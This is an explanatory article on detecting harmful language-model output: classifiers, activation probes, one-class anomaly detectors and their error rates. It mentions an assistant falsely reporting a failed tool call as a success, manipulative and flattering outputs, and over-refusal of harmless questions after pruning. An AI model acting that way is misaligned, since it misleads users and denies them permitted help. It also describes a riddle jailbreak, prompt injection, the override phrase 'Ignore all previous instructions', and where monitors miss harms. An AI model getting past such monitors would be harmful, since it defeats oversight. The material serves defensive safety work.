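# Anomaly detection for unsafe model outputs: sensitivity and false alarms

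## What does a broad detector of harmful output do, and how can it be wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write things that their developers do not want anyone to receive, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, working malware, or a false claim that a task succeeded. Developers train the models to avoid this, but the training sometimes fails, so many also run a separate system called a *detector*. It gives each text a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, the *threshold*. Some detectors look only for the kinds of harm they were trained to find. A *broad* detector is meant to flag kinds of harmful output for which nobody gave it examples. The idea comes from anomaly detection, an older field that looks for departures from the normal instead of recognising each specific type of fault.

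### One exchange, from text to action

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, includes an example that is easy to trace through a detector. A user asks the model, as a riddle, how to capture "winter's breath", the child of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues point to hydrogen and salt. The model explains how to collect the first, combine it with the second and cool the vapour. The answer is a disguised recipe for hydrochloric acid, a mild stand-in for the weapons chemistry the paper is about.

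The detector computes a number from the text, and a higher number means the text is more suspect. Software then compares the number with a threshold and takes some action if the number is higher. The scale depends on the detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses one score that typically runs from 50 to 100 and another with far smaller values, so a threshold chosen for one would not work for the other.

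An alarm can lead to something other than a refusal. On its Fable models, Anthropic may hand a blocked request to a less capable model, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the fallback. OpenAI runs additional checks on other requests, which delays the answer. A developer can also send the conversation to a human reviewer, or just log the alarm. Cunningham and colleagues used a form of logging called shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic without changing anything for the user. Their final system flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

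A detector can score the request alone, the output alone, or the *exchange*, meaning the request together with the output, and the choice makes a large difference. A score for the request measures what the user asked for, even though the model may well have declined. An innocent request can also lead to a bad output. In one of Feng and colleagues' test conversations, a user asks an assistant to put "buy groceries" on a to-do list, the software call fails, and the assistant reports success. Detecting the lie requires both the error message and the output. Without the clues, the answer to the riddle reads as bad poetry, so a detector that scores outputs alone misses it.

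Anthropic's earlier system used one detector for requests and another for outputs. Testers trying to break it found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against a single detector that scored the request and output together, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two is a small count, but the riddle shows why one would expect the improvement. The single detector cost about 50% more to run. On the request side, Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

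### Three designs

The most common design is a *supervised classifier*, which developers build by starting from a list of harms and training on labelled examples of safe and harmful text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard as the leading family of this type. Llama Guard uses a taxonomy of prohibited content and checks both prompts and responses. Anthropic trained the classifiers in the riddle paper on synthetic examples built around written rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

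A *shared-feature detector* checks for something that many kinds of harmful text have in common. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading or writing text. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests as a "harmfulness direction". Their detector, Latent Guard, uses this internal signal and did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better on several types of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safety training). Latent Guard scored requests rather than outputs, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some support for a shared feature in outputs, since removing the model weights behind one type of harm also reduced harmful responses of other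 types.

The border between these two designs is blurry. Finding the shared feature still requires harmful examples, and Zhao and colleagues report that their direction varies from one category of risk to another. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector built from safety-related neurons across a model's layers, which could be classed as either design. A detector is "shared-feature" if it relies on the assumption that the feature will also appear in harms outside the examples.

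A *one-class detector* uses no harmful examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) define the task as using safe texts x₁ to xₙ, drawn from some distribution P, to build a function s that gives large values to texts that would be unusual under P. The detector calls a new text x unsafe if s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) similarly use a detector that learns what acceptable prompts look like, and their tests also mostly score prompts. The concern is that a one-class detector measures only how unusual a text is, which is different from how harmful it is.

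The main reason to accept that worry is that lists of known threats lag behind new ones. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the situation to the arms race in computer security, where defenders patch each attack after it appears while similar attacks remain open. Their best example is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which for 22 months overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models. Building a defence takes much more effort than writing a new attack.

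To measure the gap on whole conversations, Feng and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on data that deliberately excluded certain failures, then tested it on those failures. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alarm, the classifier caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kind it had trained on. Across seven kinds it had not trained on, it caught an average of 31.3%, ranging from 82.7% for outputs that try to control the user to 0.0% for insecure code. (The paper's own average of 38.8% also counts the familiar kind.) *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that many specialised detectors missed even openly harmful prompts, with detection rates of 0% in categories such as malware, while general-purpose frontier models did better at the same job.

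### The immune system as a model

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades earlier. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) starts from the premise that security policies, programs and configurations all contain mistakes, so perfect protection is impossible. It draws eleven design principles from the vertebrate immune system, whose defences are also unreliable. One is anomaly detection, the ability to catch invaders that the body has never encountered. Another is "imperfect detection". A less specific lymphocyte (a white blood cell that works as a small detector) can recognise more kinds of microbe but is worse at catching any particular one. Broad detectors of text face the same trade-off between breadth and accuracy.

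Their sketch already included a counterpart to the false alarm, autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself. The body guards against this by destroying maturing lymphocytes that bind to its own proteins. A computer could likewise discard any detector that fires on normal behaviour.

Biologists divide vertebrate immunity into two branches. Innate immunity uses a limited number of receptors encoded in the genome, which bind to molecules that whole classes of microbe share. Adaptive immunity makes its receptors during the animal's life by rearranging and mutating genes, as *Inflammasomes as Targets for Adjuvants* describes, and it retains a memory of the specific microbes it has encountered. A shared-feature detector resembles the innate branch. Other detectors imitate the adaptive branch, such as the jailbreak detector in *From static to adaptive* (2025), which has an updatable memory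 modelled on immune memory. But the analogy is loose, and people draw it differently. Somayaji and colleagues compared innate immunity to passwords and file permissions and put anomaly detection on the adaptive side.

Slips, a network intrusion detection system, borrows from both branches of the immune system to reduce false positives, though its designers call their use of immunology "at best simplistic, and at worst completely wrong". Its innate layer runs fast, generic checks, such as one for port scans, which the designers accept will often be wrong. An alarm from this layer triggers a mild response, a block in the local firewall. The adaptive layer is meant to hold precise detectors that are slow to activate. Each would be tested against stored benign traffic and discarded if it matched any. Slips cuts a suspect machine off from the local network only when a pattern typical of attacks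 coincides with an independent sign of damage, such as a sudden change in the machine's behaviour. The plan is sensible, but much of it is still a design and the adaptive layer has yet to be built, so it doesn't show that the error rate is lower.

Layering detectors does work for language models. Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a first detector that uses little compute scores every exchange and passes the suspect ones, around 10% of traffic, to a more accurate second detector. An alarm at the first stage only leads to a closer look, so many false alarms are acceptable there.

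The analogy breaks down because harmful text has no fixed feature comparable to the molecules that innate receptors recognise. Those molecules are essential to the microbe, and *The Role of Toll Like Receptors in Pregnancy* notes that the microbe cannot alter them without endangering its own life. The acid recipe, by contrast, is still harmful when translated into riddles. Disguise can make the model less accurate, however. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks that scatter the request and obscure the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. This is a weak version of the microbe's constraint, and the gap between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer disguise could reduce accuracy even less. The assistant that lied about the shopping list did not face this constraint because it used no disguise,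 and its output may simply have little in common with a bomb recipe.

A second, less often mentioned mismatch is that innate receptors also bind to molecules from harmless microbes, so even in the body the shared mark indicates the presence of microbes rather than disease.

### Counting the errors

A detector is correct when it flags a harmful output or lets a harmless one through. Its two possible errors are a *missed detection*, which is a harmful output it does not flag, and a false alarm, which is a harmless output it flags. In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs on a scale from 0 to 1.

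| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Harmful, missed | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless, let through | 990 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 60 / 100 = 60% | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | 60 / 70 = 86% | 95 / 295 = 32% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags. Papers also call it recall, power or the true positive rate. The *false positive rate*, or FPR, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and it depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the detector. If harmful outputs were rarer than the one in eleven in the table, precision would drop at both thresholds, but sensitivity and the FPR would not change.

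Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 finds 35 more harmful outputs and adds 190 false alarms. Every output that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.4, so lowering the threshold can add alarms of both kinds but can't remove any. Moving the threshold therefore trades missed harmful outputs against false alarms, and the best setting depends on how much harm each error does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives an example of a developer choosing to err on the side of caution by having its classifier block a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign.

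Two further measures compare detectors without fixing a threshold in advance. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against FPR as the threshold moves. Joining the table's two points to the corners of that plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.93. *FPR@95* is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful items, which is 20% for this detector.

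A detector can have a high AUROC, such as 0.93, and still miss most harmful outputs at a low FPR. Suppose a second detector catches only 20% of harmful outputs at a 1% FPR but 95% at a 10% FPR. The same calculation gives it an AUROC of 0.93 too. Its FPR@95 is half the first detector's, but a company that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would catch three times as many harmful outputs with the first. Real detectors have AUROCs in this range. On the activations of the model LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues' one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a supervised *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations. Neither figure shows how many harmful outputs the detector would catch at a false positive rate acceptable to a developer.

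Reducing both errors together takes a score that better separates harmful from harmless texts. Feng and colleagues got a modest improvement by adding to their supervised classifier a measure of how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations. Average sensitivity to the seven unseen harms rose from 31.3% to 38.1% with the FPR still at 1%. But that 1% refers to safe conversations like those in the training data. When the researchers machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them and the combined detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure reduced this to 7.6%, with no loss of sensitivity. A false positive rate applies only to the kind of harmless text it was measured on, and a detector that looks for unusual text will make most of its mistakes on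 harmless text that its builders forgot to include.

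## Do harmful outputs share features that a detector can learn once?

A shared-feature detector works only if malware, hate speech and instructions for poisoning someone share features that it can detect. There is good evidence that models use some of the same internal mechanisms to write many kinds of harmful text. It is much less clear that a detector can detect those mechanisms, and most of the relevant studies scored users' requests rather than the model's outputs.

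### Removing the weights behind harmful responses

The best evidence that harmful outputs share features comes from deliberately damaging models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights a model needs to write something harmful. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and unlike activations, they don't change with the text it is processing. The researchers set the weights they found to zero and tested what the model could still do.

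They began with 412 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful response that the model had written after the researchers disabled its refusals. For each pair they computed the loss, L = −log p(response | request), which is small when the model gives the response a high probability. They then gave each weight w the score

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w,

averaged over all the pairs. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(w). Take an invented weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so zeroing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response roughly 10% less likely. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model produce the response. A positive score marks a weight that holds the response back, and the researchers left those in place.

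Many weights that help a model write malware also help it write other text. To protect these, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless tasks. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is probably worth keeping. They listed the top-scoring weights for harmful responses and those for harmless tasks, then zeroed the weights that appeared only on the first list. They chose the length of each list using separate validation examples.

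The researchers zeroed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's parameters (weights), or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful text, while their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed largely intact. Their ability to follow instructions declined most. An automated grader scored the outputs from 0 to 1 on how far they complied and how specific their information was. The researchers also tried many different amounts of pruning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Among the settings that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 percentage points, the best one cut the harm score by 82.3%, even with refusals disabled.

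Two controls make the result more convincing. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Using the same method to remove factual knowledge also reduced the ability to write harmful responses, so the method does not cleanly isolate every ability it targets.

The most important test for a broad detector was whether weights found from one category of harm also affected others. The researchers found weights using a single category, after deleting any example that also belonged to the category they would test on. For instance, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data when testing malware weights on privacy violations. Weights found from malware alone still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the same held for almost every pair of categories. The researchers also compared the lists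 of weights using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. Lists for different harm categories overlapped consistently, whereas those for a harm category and a set of trivia questions had almost nothing in common.

Much of this organisation seems to come from alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at successive stages of training, with refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points of trivia accuracy allowed. Pruning cut harm by 38.5% in the copy that had learned from example responses, and by 94.1% in the copy from the next stage, where the model learns to prefer acceptable responses to unacceptable ones. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, the reduction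 was 39.7%. Model size also mattered. In the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers could not separate harmful writing from general ability. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general.

If alignment training does create the shared component, the component may correspond less to harm than to whatever the model has learned to refuse. This would fit a side effect of pruning, after which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the pruning apparently extended this refusal to harmless financial questions. The two Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered anyway. A detector built on such a feature would probably raise false alarms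 near the topics that models refuse, and miss harms that nobody trained a model to refuse.

### From mechanism to signal

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they found are necessary for harmful responses, not that they are sufficient. If one keeps only those weights and zeroes the others, the model stops working, because writing malware also takes grammar and programming knowledge. A detector cannot use these weights directly, since a weight has the same value whether the model is writing a bomb recipe or a birthday poem. It would need an activation that changes when those weights contribute to a harmful response, and Orgad and colleagues did not look for one.

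There is also reason to doubt that detectors usually pick up such a signal. The researchers applied their method to three other abilities: refusing a harmful request, explaining why it is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is. The lists of weights for these abilities and for harmful writing barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. Models that had mostly lost the ability to write harmful responses could still recognise a harmful request. In Llama, recognition was so closely tied to general language ability that the researchers could not remove it without wrecking the model. Producing harm and recognising it are therefore largely separate in these models, and a probe that reads recognition may get no benefit from the weights shared in producing harm.

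The sharing also has limits. In *emergent misalignment*, training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers induced it with three kinds of data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports) and found that zeroing the weights identified from one kind often reduced the misbehaviour caused by another. But zeroing the weights behind harmful responses did not reduce emergent misalignment. Unsafe outputs therefore seem to fall into at least two groups, each with its own set of shared weights. There is no obvious reason why a detector that learned the common feature of one group would also detect the other.

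### Probes on unfamiliar requests

If harm leaves a common trace in a model's activations, a probe trained on some harmful texts should detect others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on requests in *False Sense of Security*, using seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the activations at the end of the request and was trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two collections, but the researchers report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections.

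The detailed results vary a little more than that, and accuracy fell much further on harmful requests than on harmless ones. It fell by 4.2 to 20.8 points on an unfamiliar harmless collection, and by 56.2 to 99.4 points on two unfamiliar harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Because these two contain only harmful requests, accuracy on them equals sensitivity, and no probe reached 44%. One caught none of HarmBench. The typical error was therefore a missed detection. Larger models did not help. With the same training data, a probe on the Llama model with 70 billion parameters caught 13% of HarmBench, while a probe on the version with 8 billion caught 29%.

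To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. For AdvBench and HarmBench, GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions without changing their meaning, and the probes flagged only between 0% and 17%. Since the content was harmless both times, the probes must have been responding to the phrasing. Like other monitors, they also responded to explicit wording. They flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

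The researchers also compared the probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar collections, it scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting tests because it shows only that the collections are easy to tell apart. A probe could still score well on them by detecting harmfulness.

The models contain the information a better detector would need. When the researchers asked three of them whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on the first, middle and last layers failed in much the same way, so the choice of layer was not the problem. Alignment training, which strongly concentrated the weights in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, made almost no difference to how well a probe transferred. On AdvBench, a probe caught 34.2%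 of requests with the aligned version of Gemma-3-4b and 33.1% with the version from before alignment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 41.7% with the aligned version and 46.7% with the earlier one.

One limitation is that each probe was trained on only one harmful collection and one harmless collection, with at most 500 requests in each. If all the harmful examples share one style and all the harmless ones share another, a probe can separate them by style alone, and the training data contains no counterexamples to correct this. Training on many collections at once would be a more generous test.

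### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran that test with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. The malicious inputs included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material such as emails or the output of software tools so that a model will follow them. The probes again scored only inputs, not model outputs.

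The usual way to evaluate such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. Researchers pool all the data, split it at random into five parts, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. The training data excludes the test examples but includes others from the same datasets. *Leave-one-dataset-out testing* removes that advantage. Researchers train the probe on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. Fomin ran 17 such rounds after merging two nearly identical datasets.

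For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996 and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. Across the four models in the main comparison, the ordinary method inflated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01. Still, 0.912 is far better than guessing. With more varied training data, part of what the probe learned did carry over to a source it had never seen, which is a better result than Wang and colleagues' near-total failures would have led one to expect. (The two studies are not strictly comparable, because one reports AUROC and the other accuracy.)

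The probes' performance varied widely across models and datasets, which is hidden in the averages. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of one dataset of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught 0%. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, even though its training data included AdvBench, another list of plainly harmful requests. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.4% on a collection of everyday instructions to 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron.

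The Llama probe covered a wider range of harmful requests than Llama Guard, a supervised classifier. With its threshold raised so that it flagged 3.7% of harmless inputs, the probe caught 64.7% of plainly harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard flagged 3.0% of harmless inputs and caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, the type its developers had in mind, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

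Cross-validation makes a probe look much better than it is because many of the datasets had only one label. Six of the 17 were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless, so a feature that identifies the source of one of these texts also identifies its label. A probe can score well by learning that corporate emails are harmless, which was true in Fomin's data but is useless as a general rule. Machine-learning researchers call this *shortcut learning*: a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the question. To check whether a probe could take this shortcut, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once, which ideally stand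 for single concepts. A similar classifier using the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time.

To estimate how much the probes depended on such clues, Fomin measured how much each feature's coefficient, the weight the probe gives it, changed when a dataset was left out of training. Let w be the coefficient when the probe trains on every dataset, and let w₍₋ᵢ₎ be the coefficient when it trains without dataset i. The feature's retention is the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all the datasets. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 0.8 with every dataset and 0.1 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.125, and nearly all of its apparent value depends on those emails.

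Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most influential features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 gives estimates from 14% to 56%. Some of the shortcuts would be hard to spot by other means. About four in ten of those on Llama fired much more often on malicious inputs than on harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of danger until the relevant dataset was left out.

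Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the inflated scores. Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because the remaining features carried much of the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. Some signs of where a text came from seem to also be signs that it is dangerous, which is plausible because an attack hidden in an email will look like both an email and an attack. None of seven standard corrections closed the gap.

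Leave-one-dataset-out testing is stricter than cross-validation, but the withheld dataset may contain the same kinds of harm as the training data. For example, AdvBench stays in training when HarmBench is the test set. The results are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well a detector would catch a harm that nobody anticipated. For everyday use, Fomin points out that they could err in either direction, depending on how closely the datasets resemble real traffic.

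### Two attempts at a better reading

Models classify requests well when asked, so one remedy is to ask before probing. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin used software to add a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the user's answer is unaffected and the extra computation is small.

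The researchers evaluated three models with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 datasets of requests, nine of which contained malicious examples. They also tried instructions with parts missing. One version included a request for a classification but only the labels A and B, with no explanation of what they meant. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

| Model | Measure | No instruction | Labels A and B | Labels malicious and benign |
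|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| | Sensitivity at 1% FPR | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking on Llama and Gemma by about 3 to 4 points, and the empty labels did nearly as well as the real ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the meaning of the labels mattered more. On Llama, the real labels raised sensitivity by about 20 percentage points, while the empty ones reduced it. Qwen changed little either way. An instruction to read the message carefully barely improved the ranking on Llama, but on Gemma it raised sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by about 17 points.

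For each source of malicious requests, David and Fomin computed the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one, much as Zhao and colleagues did for their harmfulness direction. On Gemma without any added text, the directions from different sources were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Adding the classification instruction raised the average to 0.90. A direction computed from all sources but one separated the held-out source's malicious requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and about 0.93 with it. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. This is fairly direct evidence that malicious requests from different sources share a feature, and that a very simple detector can read it. On Gemma, though, any added text had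 much the same effect on this measure, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, so part of the benefit there comes from reading the activations at a later point.

Each dataset was absent from training when it was tested, but the attacks were not new in kind, because other jailbreaks and prompt injections remained in the training data. The evidence is also not very independent, since all 13 datasets appear in *When Benchmarks Lie* and the two papers share an author. The later study leaves out the Enron emails, which had caused the most false alarms, and all the datasets of injections hidden in emails and tool outputs. It treats anything beyond chat-style requests as conjecture and does not claim that its probe detects harmfulness itself.

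Even with the best instruction, the probes missed nearly all the harmful examples in some datasets at a strict threshold. One such dataset, Mosscap, is a collection of attempts to get a model to reveal a password. With the real labels, the probe on Gemma ranked these attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.916, but caught only 3.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The probe on Qwen caught 0.5%.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (September 2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi are more optimistic about probes, with less reason. They trained small neural networks as probes on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe had 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the main model's total, and ran in under a millisecond. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and reach 100 for a perfect detector, were 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0.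 The researchers describe these as tests on harmful prompts, although BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together.

None of these test sets was truly new, because the researchers trained and tested each probe on different portions of the same collection. Wang and colleagues' probes reached accuracy above 98% under the same arrangement. The study also used only the straightforward requests in WildJailbreak and left out the jailbreaks. In its favour, each collection contains both safe and unsafe examples, so a probe could not succeed merely by recognising the collection. It could still have used other regularities, such as the way unsafe questions tend to begin.

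The comparison with larger detectors has the same weakness. On Aegis 2.0 the probe beat Llama Guard 3, which scored 77.3, but the probe had trained on thousands of examples from Aegis itself. Khatri and colleagues also conclude that the model stores safety information in a linearly separable form, meaning that a flat boundary could divide safe from unsafe. Their six-layer probe can draw curved boundaries, so its success does not establish that. They do show that a probe that needs little compute can work well on traffic that resembles its training data, but whether it can detect unfamiliar harms remains an open question.

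### Families of harm

These results fit several families of harm, each with its own shared features, better than they fit a single feature common to everything harmful. The best-supported family is the content that alignment training teaches models to refuse. Pruning transferred well within this family, as did probes trained on many sources, though less reliably. Emergent misalignment looks like a separate family. Feng and colleagues' results on whole conversations also fit this pattern, since their classifier recognised some unfamiliar failures well but did not recognise insecure code at all. Insecure code looks like ordinary programming help and contains no alarming words, and a model has little reason to have learned to refuse the request that led to it.

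The weakness in the case for shared features is that the evidence on outputs and the evidence on detectors come from different experiments. Orgad and colleagues scored outputs but did not build a detector, and the probe studies worked almost entirely with inputs. A model's recognition of a dangerous request may transfer across harm categories more or less easily than any trace left by a dangerous answer. An experiment could test this directly by training probes on the outputs of one harm category and testing them on the outputs of another, with the same care to remove overlapping examples.

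For now, a developer who trains on varied examples of refused content can expect the detector to rank similar content from a new source above most harmless text. For requests, an AUROC somewhat above 0.9 is realistic. Even with AUROCs in that range, detectors in David and Fomin's test with the real labels caught only 35% to 51% of malicious requests on average at a 1% false positive rate. Developers have no good basis for expecting even that much on a family that is missing from the training data. This is the main attraction of one-class detectors, which learn only from safe text.

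## Can a detector learn only what safe text looks like?

A one-class detector measures how far a new text lies from a set of safe examples. Whether it works depends on how that distance is defined and whether harmful text actually lies far from safe text.

### Turning text into distances

The detector first converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of often about a thousand numbers. It does this with a text encoder, a language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. "How do I bake bread?" should end up near "What is a good recipe for a loaf?" and far from a question about tax law. The encoder is usually separate from the chatbot, although Chen and colleagues use the chatbot's own activations instead.

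The simplest score is the straight-line distance from a new embedding to the average of the safe ones. This treats every direction alike, even if safe texts vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for the difference. Let μ be the average of the safe embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The distance of a text x is then

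D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

In an invented example with only two coordinates, the safe texts have an average of (0, 0), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the coordinates is 0.9, so a safe text with a high first coordinate nearly always has a high second one.

| New text | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 4.5 |

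With a threshold of 3, plain distance passes both texts, while Mahalanobis distance flags the second. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is unremarkable by itself, but the two almost never occur together in safe texts. If the safe texts followed a bell-shaped distribution, fewer than 1 in 20,000 would lie that far out.

The correction can matter a great deal with real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings. The AUROC was 0.733 for plain distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

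### Modelling the safe examples

A *one-class support vector machine* fits a boundary around most of the safe examples and flags whatever falls outside. It compares a new text x with each safe example xᵢ using a similarity function K, commonly exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and drops towards 0 as they move apart. The new text is inside the boundary if Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) is at least ρ. Fitting sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ, and usually leaves most weights at zero, so only examples on or outside the boundary affect the sum. The builder chooses a number ν between 0 and 1 that caps the share of safe examples left outside, so ν = 0.05 leaves out at most 5% of them.

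A *Gaussian mixture* describes the safe examples as several overlapping clusters, each with its own centre, shape and share of the data. Together the clusters give a density p(x), which is high where safe texts are common, and the score is −log p(x). With a single cluster, this ranks texts exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. More clusters help when safe text falls into separate groups, such as programming questions and recipes. A text halfway between those groups could lie close to the overall average and still get a high score, because few safe texts are there. In *Forte*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) tried the mixture and the support vector machine on images. The mixture did well when the normal data formed clusters, and they recommend the support vector machine when the data forms one cohesive group.

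A language model can also learn what safe text looks like. Feng and colleagues trained one to predict whole safe conversations, then scored new conversations by its average *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts each successive word fragment. Adding this score to their supervised classifier raised average sensitivity to unfamiliar harms from 31.3% to 36.3% at a 1% false positive rate. Perplexity helped with extreme flattery, where much of the wording is odd. It didn't help with assistants that lied about a failed software call, because only a few words in those conversations are unusual and averaging over the rest hides them.

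### How Trust The Typical works

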